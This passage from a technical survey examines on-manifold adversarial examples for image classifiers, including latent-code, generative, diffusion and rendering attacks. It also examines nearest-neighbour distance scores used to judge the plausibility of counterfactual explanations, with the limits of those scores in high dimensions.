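For images, Stutz and colleagues moved along the manifold by changing an image's latent code. An encoder turns the image $x$ into a code $z$, and a decoder turns the altered code back into an image. The attack looks for the change $\zeta$ that most increases the loss of the classifier $f$:

$$\max_{\zeta} L\big(f(\mathrm{dec}(z + \zeta)), y\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\zeta\|_\infty \le \eta$$

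Stutz and colleagues set the budget $\eta$, the most that each number in the code can change, to 0.3. On FONTS, the decoder is the program that draws the letters, so every result is on the true manifold. For the other datasets, they trained a VAE-GAN, which combines an encoder and a decoder with a third network that learns to tell decoded images from real ones. Each latent code had ten numbers, which the attack had to keep between −2 and 2.

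The attack on FONTS shifted, rotated or stretched the letters. With the learned decoders, it often changed the thickness or small details of a character, and it removed the collar from a pullover in Fashion-MNIST. These on-manifold examples were much harder to find than ordinary adversarial examples.

A small change to a latent code can alter what the image shows, so the attack needs a separate condition to protect the label. Stutz and colleagues define an on-manifold adversarial example as an altered image $\tilde{x}$ on the manifold for which

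$$f(\tilde{x}) \neq y \quad \text{but} \quad p(y \mid \tilde{x}) > p(y' \mid \tilde{x}) \ \text{ for all } y' \neq y$$

Here $p(y \mid \tilde{x})$ is the probability, under the true data distribution, that the image $\tilde{x}$ has the label $y$. The original label must therefore remain the most likely one. A 5 that has been reshaped until it is more likely to be a 6 fails this condition.

Nobody knows these probabilities for real images, so Stutz and colleagues trained a separate VAE-GAN for each class, assuming that a decoder trained only on 5s will generate only 5s. When they used a single VAE-GAN for all classes, some images changed class even after they cut the budget to 0.1. Even when the class is fixed, an image can look like it belongs to another class. The FONTS program can rotate a letter by up to 90 degrees, and an H on its side looks like an I with serifs, and I is also one of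 the ten classes.

### On-manifold errors as generalisation errors

A generalisation error is a mistake on a new example from the data distribution. Stutz and colleagues argue that on-manifold adversarial examples are generalisation errors, because the data distribution could have produced them. If so, a network that makes fewer mistakes on ordinary test images should also be harder to fool with on-manifold examples.

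They tested this by training networks on between 250 and 40,000 images, with five networks for each size. On FONTS and EMNIST, the success rate of the on-manifold attack closely tracked the test error as both fell. The success rate of the ordinary attack hardly changed, and with one simple type of network it stayed near 100% whatever the test error.

More training data could have lowered both the test error and the on-manifold success rate without the two being otherwise connected. But Stutz and colleagues also trained networks on images from the latent attack. On FONTS, this substantially reduced the test error, especially when there were few training images, so the attack's images contained information useful for the task. By contrast, networks given ordinary adversarial training needed roughly 1.5 to 2 times as much data to reach the same accuracy.

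The evidence is weaker for datasets whose manifolds are harder to learn. On Fashion-MNIST, the success rate followed the test error less closely, and training on the attacked images helped little. Training helped again when Stutz and colleagues replaced the VAE-GANs with shifts, rotations and similar transformations, which suggests that the problem lay with the VAE-GANs. On CelebA, where the classifier labelled photographs of celebrities' faces as male or female, the success rate again fell with the test error, but most of the attacked images did not look realistic. Even on FONTS, where the true manifold was available for comparison, a learned decoder produced a misshapen A that was not on that manifold.

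The claim is therefore best supported on FONTS and EMNIST. It also concerns where the errors lie, not how often they would occur by chance. The errors on the spheres count as generalisation errors too, although none appeared among 20 million random points.

### Curves with a known generator

Neither experiment can show whether an on-manifold error is an obvious mistake or an understandable one. People cannot judge points on a 500-dimensional sphere, and a separate manifold for each class leaves out the boundary between classes, where the difficult cases are. In *When adversarial examples are excusable*, Kindermans and Staats (2022) created Squiggles, an image dataset in which they could locate that boundary. The task is to say whether a curve crosses itself.

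In the main version, a latent code of 1,200 numbers sets the height, frequency and phase of 300 sine waves, which together trace a curve. To find the correct label, a program joins 100 points along the curve with straight lines and checks whether any of these lines cross. The program then draws the curve as a greyscale image of 60 × 60 pixels. Gradients can pass from the classifier through the drawing back to the latent code, so an attack can move along the true manifold and recompute the label after each attempt.

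Kindermans and Staats trained a ResNet-34, a standard image classifier, on 66,355,200 curves, showing it each curve once. It classified 98.75% of new curves correctly. Training on fewer images lowered the accuracy, to 89.35% with about 33,000 images and 97.95% with two million.

#### Measuring the difficulty of a curve

A curve is difficult if a small change to its latent code would change its correct label. Kindermans and Staats estimated the distance from each code to the true class boundary by running a gradient attack on the code with nine budgets between 0.01875 and 4.8, measured in Euclidean distance. The smallest budget that changed the label gave an upper limit on the distance. They took the gradients from a network trained on curves from a different generator, so that the estimate would be less likely to reflect the mistakes of the network under study.

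About 6% of all curves lay within 0.01875 of the boundary, a tiny distance given that two random codes are typically about 60 apart. Of the curves that the network misclassified, 53% lay that close. The network's ordinary mistakes were thus mostly on hard curves, many of which had a crossing that was difficult to see.

#### Attacks on the code and on the pixels

The most damaging attack on the latent code used a budget of 0.075 and reduced accuracy to 94.8%. Larger budgets did less damage because they changed the correct label of more curves, and they often made the curves easier to classify. The curves misclassified under attack tended to be closer to the true boundary than typical curves, though not as close as the network's ordinary mistakes, and they looked ambiguous to people.

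By contrast, an attack on the pixels with a Euclidean budget of 0.15, a change that is very hard to see, reduced accuracy to 12.86%. The misclassified curves were no closer to the true boundary than ordinary curves, and the attack worked on easy and difficult curves alike. Kindermans and Staats are confident that nearly all the resulting images were off-manifold.

The latent attack roughly quadrupled the error rate, from 1.25% to 5.2%. It did not try to keep the correct label unchanged, and an attack that did might find more errors. But this is unlikely to explain a gap as large as the one between 5% and 87%.

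To test whether leaving the manifold was the problem, Kindermans and Staats trained another network on images with random noise added to every pixel. The noise moved an image about 32 times as far as the pixel attack did, so attacked images now fell within the region covered in training. Accuracy under the pixel attack rose from 12.86% to 92.84%, and the remaining errors were mostly on difficult curves. This fits the off-manifold account, but training on noise also makes a network less sensitive to small changes in general, which could also explain the improvement.

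Kindermans and Staats repeated the experiment with images of 120 × 120 pixels. The strongest latent attack reduced accuracy only slightly, from 99.59% to 98.62%, but standard networks became more vulnerable to pixel attacks. With noise training, accuracy was 88.52% under a pixel attack with the same average change per pixel as before, a little lower than on the smaller images. They expect noise training to work less well on photographs, partly because photograph collections are smaller and their labels are less reliable.

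### A conflicting result

In *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples*, Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2022) came to the opposite conclusion, that on-manifold attacks succeed more often than off-manifold ones. They also searched over latent codes, but used generators trained on real image datasets. The table shows their networks' accuracy under projected gradient descent on either the pixels or the latent code.

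| Dataset | Attacks used in training | No attack | Pixel attack | Latent attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | None | 98.82% | 3.92% | 10.74% |
| MNIST | Pixel | 98.73% | 95.51% | 15.53% |
| MNIST | Latent | 98.63% | 2.11% | 96.78% |
| CIFAR-10 | None | 91.80% | 5.39% | 3.41% |
| CIFAR-10 | Pixel | 80.72% | 50.18% | 8.51% |
| CIFAR-10 | Latent | 78.93% | 3.21% | 26.66% |
| ImageNet | None | 74.72% | 0.00% | 0.26% |
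| ImageNet | Pixel | 73.31% | 38.88% | 7.23% |
| ImageNet | Latent | 78.10% | 0.03% | 27.53% |

For networks with standard training, the CIFAR-10 results support the claim by two percentage points, but pixel attacks did slightly more damage on ImageNet and clearly more on MNIST. Xiao and colleagues also tested CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs. The latent attack was stronger there, reducing accuracy to 0.34%, compared with 7.31% for the pixel attack.

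The latent attack had a large advantage only against networks trained on pixel attacks. Networks trained on latent attacks were much more vulnerable to pixel attacks. These results show that neither kind of training protects against the other attack, but not that one attack is stronger in general.

#### Quality, budget and labels

A latent attack left 94.8% accuracy on Squiggles, while Xiao and colleagues' latent attack left 3.41% on CIFAR-10. One reason is the quality of the generators. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that their CIFAR-10 generator was not good enough and that even a small change to the latent code produced a blurred image. A network trained on sharp photographs may fail because of the blur alone. Testing the network on images decoded from unchanged codes would show how much of the drop came from the generator, but the published comparison gives accuracy on the original photographs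 instead.

The budgets for the pixel and latent attacks are not comparable. On CIFAR-10, the pixel attack could change each pixel value by up to 8/255, while the latent attack had a budget of 0.1 in the units of the latent code. Xiao and colleagues chose the latent budgets by looking at the quality of the generated images, and note that the resulting change in the image can be large. A latent attack may therefore succeed because it changes the image much more than the pixel attack does.

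Xiao and colleagues told the generator which class to draw, relied on it to preserve that label, and did not check the labels afterwards. On Squiggles, many larger latent attacks changed the correct label, and Kindermans and Staats could exclude these cases only because they recomputed the correct label. Otherwise, they would have counted a network as fooled when it correctly recognised the new class.

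On MNIST, a network trained on latent attacks classified 96.78% of the attacked digits correctly, so most of them must still have contained enough information to identify the class. Accuracy under a weaker, single-step latent attack was 99.66%, higher than the 98.63% for genuine digits, so the generated digits may have been easier to recognise than real ones. On CIFAR-10, the same kind of training gave an accuracy of only 26.66%. This could be because the attacked images were blurred or no longer showed their original class, or because the attack remained effective.

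#### An attack with equal budgets

Xiao and colleagues also ran a test that avoids the problem of unequal budgets. For each class in CIFAR-10, they found the directions in pixel space along which the training images vary most and least, then restricted the attack to one group or the other with the same Euclidean budget. Accuracy was 12% under attacks along the 500 directions of greatest variation, 22% along the 500 directions of least variation, and 5.27% under an unrestricted attack.

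For an adversarially trained network and 1,000 directions, the two figures were 58.74% and 66.43%, but the text is inconsistent about which figure belongs to which group.

The directions of greatest variation only roughly approximate the manifold. Natural images have far fewer than 500 intrinsic dimensions, so most points in a flat 500-dimensional space are not realistic images. The result still suggests that a standard network is somewhat more sensitive to changes in directions where the data vary. This is compatible with the earlier finding by Shamir and colleagues that attacks barred from the manifold had to move an image hardly any further. On CIFAR-10, they excluded only 128 directions and left 2,944, whereas Xiao and colleagues compared groups of equal size. Even if each on-manifold direction is more effective, an attack has many more off-manifold directions to choose from.

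Xiao and colleagues' theory also favours off-manifold attacks. They model each class as a normal distribution and measure how much an attack raises the loss. If the data do not vary in some direction, any movement in that direction makes the loss infinite, while an on-manifold attack raises it by a finite amount. The infinity comes from their choice of loss, the negative logarithm of the data's density. Still, the model gives no reason to expect on-manifold attacks to be stronger at the same budget.

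Generator quality, budgets and label changes could together explain most of the conflict, but the published figures are not enough to tell how much each contributes. The amount of training data probably matters too, since Stutz and colleagues found that on-manifold attacks succeed more often when data are scarce. Squiggles had 66 million training images and CIFAR-10 has 50,000, so networks trained on ordinary image collections may have many more on-manifold errors than the network trained on Squiggles.

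### Images made by generative models

An attacker with a generative model does not need an original image at all. In *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018) generated images from scratch and searched for ones that a classifier would get wrong. They used a generative adversarial network (GAN), which learns to draw images that a second network cannot tell from real ones. Theirs could draw an image $G(z, y)$ of a chosen class $y$ from a latent code $z$. *AT-GAN* (2019) gives the search as

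$$\min_{z} \; \frac{\lambda_1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \max\big(|z_i - z_i^0| - \epsilon,\, 0\big) \;-\; \lambda_2 \log C\big(y \mid G(z,y)\big) \;-\; \max_{y' \neq y} \log f\big(y' \mid G(z,y)\big)$$

The sum over the $m$ numbers in the code keeps $z$ close to a random starting code $z^0$. The term with $C$ favors images that a separate classifier assigns to the intended class $y$, and the term with $f$ favors images that the target classifier assigns to another class. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the balance between the three terms.

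There is no perturbation to measure without an original image, so defences based on a perturbation budget offer no guarantee. Song and colleagues bypassed both adversarial training and certified defences, which are mathematically proven to be robust within a budget. However, the helper classifier $C$ can make mistakes, and an image it assigns to the intended class may not look real to a person. Song and colleagues therefore asked people to confirm that the images belonged to that class.

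*VENOM* (2025) defines an unrestricted adversarial example as an image that people perceive as natural and realistic but that the classifier labels differently from them. By this standard, GAN-based attacks had limited success on large datasets such as ImageNet, where the images they generated were often poor and fooled the classifier less often.

#### Diffusion models

More recent attacks use diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it over many steps until an image appears. They generate much better photographs than the GANs used in early attacks. *A Unified Framework for Stealthy Adversarial Generation via Latent Optimization* (2025) describes three of these attacks. DiffAttack changes the latent code of an existing image, AdvDiff adds gradients from a classifier while the model removes noise, and Diff-PGD alternates between attacking an image and using a diffusion model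 to clean it.

Using a diffusion model to generate an adversarial example does not guarantee that the example stays on the data manifold. *NatADiff* (2025) warns that adding classifier gradients directly to the sampling process can produce ordinary adversarial examples, which are normal images with a small perturbation. The gradients push the image in whatever direction fools the classifier, and the diffusion model may not remove the resulting pattern. *NatADiff* instead aims for what it calls natural adversarial samples, which are unmodified inputs that a classifier gets wrong.

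Some attacks use only part of the diffusion model. Many diffusion models work on a compressed version of the image, which a separate autoencoder produces and later decodes. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) alters this compressed version directly and skips the diffusion process. This is simpler, but the diffusion process is what learns which compressed versions correspond to plausible images. The autoencoder in Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, represents a 512 × 512-pixel image as 16,384 numbers. ImageNet's estimated intrinsic dimension is below 50, so most changes to these numbers probably lead away from the data manifold.

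*TAIGen* (Roy, Jain and colleagues, 2025) keeps the diffusion process but cuts it to between 3 and 20 steps, where similar attacks typically need hundreds. It reports that a defence that removes adversarial noise was less effective against its images than against those from other attacks. This may be because the images were closer to the manifold, which left the defence little to remove, or because the perturbations were harder to undo.

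A generator's manifold can also contain adversarial examples that lie off the data manifold. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an experiment in which Beerens and colleagues tampered with a diffusion model's training set. The model then produced adversarial images without guidance from a classifier. Such images are typical outputs of the generator but may not be typical of real data.

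### Changing the camera and the lighting

Researchers can use computer graphics to vary realistic images without a learned generator. Madan, Pfister and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial examples within the training distribution*, rendered about half a million images of three-dimensional objects in 11 categories. Ten numbers describe the camera, including its position and direction, and 11 describe each of up to four lights. Madan and colleagues drew all of these numbers from fixed ranges, so they knew the data distribution exactly.

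The search starts from a correctly classified image and looks for nearby camera or lighting settings that make the network fail. It doesn't need gradients. It tries a group of slightly different settings, keeps those that worsen the network's prediction most, and tries new ones around them, always within the ranges used for training.

By changing the camera, the search found an error for a ResNet-18 from 71% of the starting images, with an average change of 1.83% of the available range. Changing the lights worked for 42%, with an average change of 6.52%. Vision transformers did worse, and camera changes caused errors about 85% of the time. Even a network designed to ignore shifts in an object's position failed on 53% of the images.

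These networks also did poorly on random test images, with the ResNet-18 classifying only about 75% correctly and a vision transformer 58%. When a quarter of all views produce an error, it is not surprising that an error often lies close to a correctly classified view. The results fit the idea that on-manifold errors are generalisation errors, and are less puzzling than the errors on the spheres. The three-dimensional model guarantees that the label is correct, but a person might not recognise the object from every angle.

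Madan and colleagues also studied networks on a much simpler task, in which the two classes filled separate cubes in 20, 100 or 500 dimensions. The networks were more than 99% accurate, but the search still found an error near almost every point until the training set became very large. Going from 20 to 100 dimensions raised the number of training points needed almost a hundredfold, and in 500 dimensions even ten million were not enough. The errors lay near the edges of the classes. Similarly, the on-manifold errors on Squiggles lay closer to the true boundary than typical curves did. Madan and colleagues suggest that the errors in rendered images have the same cause, but they could not check this because they could not locate the boundary between object categories.

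For real photographs, Madan and colleagues used a model that predicts how a scene would look from a slightly different position. Small changes of viewpoint fooled both a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet and OpenAI's vision-language model CLIP. The researchers removed blurred images but could not be sure that the remaining ones belonged to the distribution of ImageNet photographs.

Whether a rendered view is in-distribution depends on the training data. *Differentiable Rendering* (2020), a survey, describes an experiment in which Alcorn and colleagues placed objects in unrestricted poses, and it classes the resulting failures as out-of-distribution. Ordinary training photographs seldom show a bus on its side, but Madan and colleagues deliberately included upside-down views in their training data. The same pose can therefore be on-manifold for one dataset and far from the data in another, even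 though a person could label it in both.

Failures found in rendered images can still be relevant to real photographs. In a preliminary experiment, *Beyond Pixel Norm-Balls* (2018) trained a CIFAR-100 classifier on 100 additional rendered images whose lighting was chosen to fool it. This improved the classifier's performance on photographs of real objects under projected lighting patterns.

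## Distance to the nearest training example

To tell whether an input is on the data manifold, researchers need to know the manifold or approximate it well. A simpler check is to find the training example closest to the input and measure the distance between them. This requires neither a model of the data distribution nor a plane like the one Stutz and colleagues built from an image's 50 nearest neighbours. The distance is in the data's own units, such as pixel brightness, and a person can look at the neighbour and judge whether the comparison makes sense.

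For an input $x$ and training examples $x_1, \dots, x_N$ with labels $y_1, \dots, y_N$, the simplest score is the distance to the nearest example:

$$s(x) = \min_i \|x - x_i\|_2$$

This score depends on a single training example, which may be an odd one. Averaging over the $k$ nearest examples, $x_{(1)}$ to $x_{(k)}$, makes it less sensitive to any one of them:

$$s_k(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \|x - x_{(j)}\|_2$$

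The search can also be limited to one class $c$, to check whether an input resembles known examples of the class it is supposed to belong to:

$$s_c(x) = \min_{i:\, y_i = c} \|x - x_i\|_2$$

In each case, a lower score is supposed to mean a more realistic input.

### Plausibility in counterfactual explanations

Researchers often use these distances to judge counterfactual explanations, which show a person what would have changed a model's decision. Guidotti (2022), in *Counterfactual explanations and how to find them*, gives the example of a bank customer whose loan application a model rejects. The explanation is a hypothetical customer whose application the model would accept, and who is identical except that they earn $15,000 a year instead of $12,000 and have no other debts. The rejection may be correct, so a counterfactual explanation is not necessarily a counterexample. But the hypothetical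 customer should be someone who could exist, because the real customer may act on the explanation.

Early methods returned the closest real example that received a different decision. The result was always realistic, but the method depends on the dataset containing a close enough example, as *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (2022) points out. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed altering the original input just enough to change the decision.

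Finding the closest counterfactual is almost the same problem that an attacker solves. Artelt and Hammer (2021), in *Convex optimization for actionable & plausible counterfactual explanations*, note that the closest counterfactuals often turn out to be adversarial examples. Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals*, trained a simple network on MNIST to over 90% accuracy and looked for changes that would make it classify a 9 as a 7. The method that makes the smallest change produced an image almost indistinguishable from the original 9, yet the network classified it as a 7 with high confidence. A method that searched over latent codes produced an image much more like a real 7.

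Researchers call a counterfactual "valid" if it changes the model's decision, whatever label a person would give it. The altered 9 is valid but useless as an explanation, so they needed a separate measure of plausibility.

#### Distance to known examples

Guidotti measures the implausibility of a set $C$ of counterfactuals by their average distance to the nearest example in the known data $X$:

$$\mathrm{impl} = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{x' \in C} \min_{x \in X} d(x', x)$$

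Guidotti compared several methods on four datasets about people, on subjects such as loans and the risk of reoffending. The three methods with the best plausibility scores each return only one counterfactual, and he attributes their scores to this. Another explanation is that they hardly changed the original record. Two of the three, including the method of Wachter and colleagues, also stayed closest to it, and anything close to a real person's record tends to be close to the data. All three also failed to find a counterfactual in many cases, so their averages may cover easier cases.

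Guidotti warns that the measure can miss unrealistic combinations of values. For example, a record of a 19-year-old with 25 years in the same job could still be close to a real record if everything else matched.

Altmeyer and colleagues replace the minimum with an average over a sample $X_c$ of training examples from the target class, such as the 7s:

$$\mathrm{impl}(x', X_c) = \frac{1}{|X_c|}\sum_{x \in X_c} \mathrm{dist}(x', x)$$

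They use an average because the nearest neighbour might be an outlier, and being close to an implausible example is not evidence that an input is plausible. *Provably Robust Bayesian Counterfactual Explanations under Model Changes* (2026) uses the same average.

The average creates a different problem, which is easiest to see with squared Euclidean distances. If $\mu$ is the average image of the class and $V$ is the mean squared distance of its members from $\mu$, then

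$$\frac{1}{|X_c|}\sum_{x \in X_c} \|x' - x\|_2^2 = \|x' - \mu\|_2^2 + V$$

The average image gets the best possible score, $V$, but for handwritten 7s that image is a blur that nobody would write. Real 7s score $2V$ on average. The formula is not exact for the plain distances that Altmeyer and colleagues use by default, but these also favour images near the middle of the class. An unusually slanted 7 would score badly even if the training set contained another just like it.

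Limiting the comparison to the target class helps with a 9 that has been altered slightly to be classified as a 7. Guidotti's formula searches all known examples, so the altered 9 scores well because it is close to other 9s. If it is compared only with 7s, it scores about as badly as an ordinary 9. How much this helps depends on how far apart the classes are.

#### Relative distance and connecting paths

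A distance that is large in a crowded region may be normal where data are sparse. Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019), in *Issues with post-hoc counterfactual explanations*, therefore use a ratio:

$$P(x') = \frac{d(x', a)}{\min_{x_i \neq a} d(a, x_i)}$$

Here $a$ is the closest training example that the model correctly assigns to the counterfactual's new class. The denominator is the distance from $a$ to its nearest neighbour among such examples. A ratio of about 1 means the counterfactual is as close to the data as the data are to one another. For one flower in an iris dataset with two measurements per flower, one method produced a counterfactual with a ratio of 0.82, while another produced one with a ratio of 12.98. The ratio still depends on very few examples, and if $a$ has a near-duplicate, the denominator is close to zero and the ratio becomes very large.

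A counterfactual can also be close to real data but separated from it by a decision boundary. This happens when a model assigns a class to a small region that contains no training examples of that class. *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability* (Laugel, Lesot and colleagues, 2019) calls a counterfactual justified only if a continuous path connects it to a correctly classified training example and the model predicts the same class all along that path. In practice, the path is a chain of points, each within a small distance $\epsilon$ of the next.

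Laugel and colleagues looked for unjustified counterfactuals near an input by sampling many points around it, out to the distance of the nearest correctly classified training example of another class. They grouped the points that the model assigned to that class into chains and checked whether each group connected to a training example. If a group did not, they widened the search. Across five combinations of dataset and classifier, between 29% and 81% of inputs had unjustified counterfactuals nearby. The average share of nearby counterfactuals that were unjustified ranged from 0.05% for the iris dataset to 26.6% for data on reoffending.

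The path requirement is less useful for adversarial examples because it relies on the model's classifications. The altered 9 would pass if a path of images that the network classifies as "7" connected it to a real 7, however strange those images were. Laugel and colleagues report that adversarial examples seemed to meet the requirement in ongoing experiments. This fits Paiton and colleagues' earlier finding that a network's errors fill large continuous regions. The published tests also used data with few dimensions, where random sampling can cover a neighbourhood reasonably well.

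Other researchers replace distance with a learned measure of plausibility. Artelt and Hammer describe a constraint that sets a minimum estimated density for the counterfactual. In *Plausible Counterfactuals*, Barredo-Arrieta and Del Ser (2020) altered attributes of celebrities' faces, such as hair colour, and used a GAN's discriminator to judge whether the results looked real.

### Why small perturbations hardly affect the score

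Suppose that an attacker adds a perturbation $\delta$ of length $r$ to an image $x$ whose nearest training example is $a$. By the triangle inequality, the straight line from the altered image to $a$ is no longer than a detour through $x$:

$$s(x + \delta) \le \|x + \delta - a\|_2 \le \|\delta\|_2 + \|x - a\|_2 = r + s(x)$$

Starting from the altered image instead gives $s(x) \le r + s(x + \delta)$, so

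$$|s(x + \delta) - s(x)| \le r$$

A perturbation of length $r$ can change the score by at most $r$, even if it turns a natural photograph into an image that no camera would produce. The same limit applies to the average over $k$ neighbours, the score for a single class and Altmeyer and colleagues' average, because each combines distances that can change by at most $r$.

For a CIFAR-10 image, with its 3,072 values, the usual budget of 8/255 per value limits the perturbation's Euclidean length to

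$$r = \frac{8}{255}\sqrt{3{,}072} \approx 1.74$$

By comparison, two uniformly random points in this space are typically about 22.6 apart. Salvatore and colleagues give the expected squared distance as 512, and 22.6 is its approximate square root.

The distance from a new photograph to its nearest training image is a more useful comparison. *Securing Transfer-Learned Networks with Reverse Homomorphic Encryption* (2025), which studies attacks that reconstruct training images, uses this distance as a threshold for deciding whether a reconstruction matches a real training image. For held-out CIFAR-10 images, the mean squared difference from the nearest training image averaged 0.1284 on a scale from −1 to 1, or a quarter of that, 0.0321, on a scale from 0 to 1. Multiplying by the 3,072 values in each image and taking the square root gives a typical distance of about 9.9.

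| Input | Distance to the nearest CIFAR-10 training image |
|---|---|
| Training photograph with a perturbation of up to 8/255 per value | At most 1.74 |
| Typical new photograph | About 9.9 |
| The same new photograph with such a perturbation | Between about 8.2 and 11.7 |
| Uniform random noise | About 16 or more |

A short calculation explains the figure for noise. Even a flat grey image, the fixed image closest to uniform noise on average, has a mean squared difference from it of 1/12 per value, which gives a distance of 16.

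The score can therefore separate photographs from pure noise, but it rates a training photograph with adversarial noise as far more realistic than an unaltered new photograph. An attacker could change every value in a training photograph by 45/255, more than five times the usual limit, and the result would still score better than a typical new photograph.

Attackers usually start from new photographs, but the score is not much better at detecting these attacks. In so many dimensions, most directions are nearly perpendicular to the line between the photograph and its neighbour. If the perturbation is exactly perpendicular, the distance rises from 9.93 to $\sqrt{9.93^2 + 1.74^2}$, or about 10.1, which is an increase of less than 2%.

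The problem is smaller when the budget is large relative to the distances between examples. The same source's threshold for MNIST converts to a distance of about 3.7. A budget of 0.3 per pixel, which Stutz and colleagues used for handwritten characters, allows a perturbation up to 8.4 long on images of this size. A training digit with that much noise could be farther from its nearest training example than a new digit is. With a budget of 0.1, the maximum length is 2.8, which is below the threshold, so the noise would again go undetected.

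### Distances in high dimensions

The number 22.6 is typical of random points in a strong sense, because nearly all pairs are about that far apart. The squared difference between two random numbers from 0 to 1 has a mean of 1/6 and a variance of 7/180. Adding up $n$ independent squared differences gives a total with a mean of $n/6$ and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{7n/180}$. For the distance itself, the standard deviation divided by the mean is approximately

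$$\frac{0.59}{\sqrt{n}}$$

For points drawn uniformly at random from a unit cube, the standard deviation of the distance between two points is about 19% of the mean distance in ten dimensions but only 1% in 3,072. If 50,000 training examples were random points in 3,072 dimensions, the nearest to a new random point would be about 21.7 away and the furthest about 23.5, so being the nearest would mean very little.

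Photographs are less extreme because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values and the images vary mainly in a few directions, so a new photograph can be 9.9 from its nearest neighbour rather than more than 20. Typical distances are still a poor guide to which changes matter. *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations* (2021) shows that as images get larger, the distance from an image to one that a classifier labels differently becomes vanishingly small compared with the typical distance between random images.

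#### Too few training examples

The nearest-neighbour distance also depends on how densely the training examples cover the manifold. The number of examples within a radius $r$ grows roughly as $r^d$ on a $d$-dimensional manifold, so the distance to the nearest of $N$ examples shrinks roughly as $N^{-1/d}$. Salvatore and colleagues estimated that a CIFAR-10 class has about 20 dimensions. Halving the distances would then take about a million ($2^{20}$) times as many photographs, or some 50 billion instead of 50,000. The number needed may be higher still, since their method underestimates the dimension unless the sample grows exponentially with it.

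More data brings neighbours closer. *OCCAM* (2024) reports that nearest-neighbour distances quickly approach zero as the sample grows, but it measured distances between the internal features of neural networks rather than pixels.

The same photograph therefore gets a different score if the training set changes size, even when the data distribution stays the same. A fixed threshold becomes easier to meet as the training set grows. If a random training example has a probability $\kappa$ of lying within the threshold of some image, the probability that at least one of $N$ examples does so is

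$$1 - (1 - \kappa)^N$$

With $\kappa = 0.0001$, this probability is 0.1% for ten examples and over 99% for 50,000. *Securing Transfer-Learned Networks with Reverse Homomorphic Encryption* uses this argument to show that a reconstruction attack can appear successful even if it returns the same image every time.

#### Generic images

Its experiments also suggest that pixel distance favours generic images. The attack uses a network that takes a classifier's weights and reconstructs one of the classifier's training images. To measure how often it would succeed by chance, the experimenters gave it random weights and checked whether its output was within the threshold of any image in a small training set. For CIFAR-10, this happened 6.3% of the time with ten training images and 38.3% with 40. They explain that the network can match a training image by chance if it produces a generic representative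 of a class.

A typical real photograph gets that close to its nearest neighbour only when compared with tens of thousands of images, but a generic image often does so when compared with just 40. This is probably for the same reason that the average image gets the best score in Altmeyer and colleagues' measure. Blurring an image removes details that would differ from those of every other image, so it can lower the distance while making the image less realistic.

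### The choice of metric

All these results depend on how one measures distance. The maximum norm, which defines many perturbation budgets, is particularly unsuitable for comparing whole images because it depends only on the pixel value that differs most. *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* (2019) found that this distance between the images it studied was nearly always close to 1. It measured how far apart classes were using the average Euclidean distance to the nearest 10% of images from other classes.

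Euclidean distance also does not reliably match how similar two images look to people. For *Image recognition from raw labels collected without annotators* (2019), the researchers had to remove training images that also appeared, sometimes slightly altered, in a test set similar to CIFAR-10. Because some extremely similar pairs were far apart in Euclidean distance, they collected the 100 closest candidates for each test image, using both Euclidean distance and a measure of structural similarity, and inspected them by eye.

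The identity of the nearest neighbour can also be unstable. *Robust Nearest Neighbour Retrieval Using Targeted Manifold Manipulation* (2025) notes that searches in pixel space often fail under minor noise. The triangle inequality limits how much a perturbation can change each distance, but it does not fix which example is closest. A perturbation of length $r$ can reduce the distance to one example by up to $r$ and increase the distance to another by the same amount. With $r = 1.74$, the order can change whenever two candidates' distances differ by less than about 3.5. The score then stays almost the same, but a person may be shown a different picture, which weakens one of the method's main attractions.

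Tables of personal data have no natural metric. As *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) explains, features such as income and length of employment have scales that do not correspond. Guidotti divides each numerical difference by a measure of how much that feature varies in the data. For categories such as occupation, he counts a mismatch as 1 and a match as 0. He also tried other combinations and got comparable results, so the ranking of methods in his benchmark may not depend much on this choice. But for an individual customer, the metric determines which hypothetical person counts as nearest, so Wachter and colleagues say the choice should depend on the case.

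### Calibration on held-out data

A raw distance of 9.9 is hard to interpret, but one can compare it with the distances of genuine examples that the model did not see during training. If $z_1, \dots, z_m$ are held-out examples, the calibrated score of an input $x$ is

$$p(x) = \frac{1 + \#\{j : s(z_j) \ge s(x)\}}{m + 1}$$

The symbol # stands for the number of held-out examples at least as far from the training set as $x$ is. A score of 0.02 means only about 2% of genuine examples are at least this far away. If $x$ comes from the same distribution as the held-out examples, it has at most a 5% chance of scoring 0.05 or lower.

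Calibration solves several of the problems above. It removes the arbitrary units and accounts for the size of the training set, because the training data covers the held-out examples just as sparsely. An ordinary photograph no longer looks suspicious just because its distance to its nearest neighbour is 9.9. In high dimensions, where distances vary little, calibration also shows whether a small difference in distance is unusual.

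The held-out examples must not include near-duplicates of training examples. Near-duplicates make genuine images seem closer to the training set than they normally are, so a test calibrated with them would reject too many new photographs. *Do We Train on Test Data?* (2019) searched the CIFAR training sets for near-duplicates of the test images. It compared a network's internal features because pixel distance alone is unreliable for finding duplicates.

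Calibration cannot change the order in which the score ranks inputs. If a perturbed training photograph is closer to the training data than every held-out photograph, it gets the best possible calibrated score. A second check could flag inputs that are unusually close to a training example, since new photographs are seldom within 1.74 of one. This would catch noise added to training photographs, along with any harmless duplicates, but not noise added to new photographs, whose distance rises from about 9.9 to about 10.1. The distances of genuine photographs probably vary by much more than that, because a plain sky is easier to match than a busy street.

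Calibration cannot correct a metric that does not reflect the differences people notice. A blurred image may still score better than a sharp one, and a familiar object seen from a new viewpoint may score worse than both.

### How far apart the classes are

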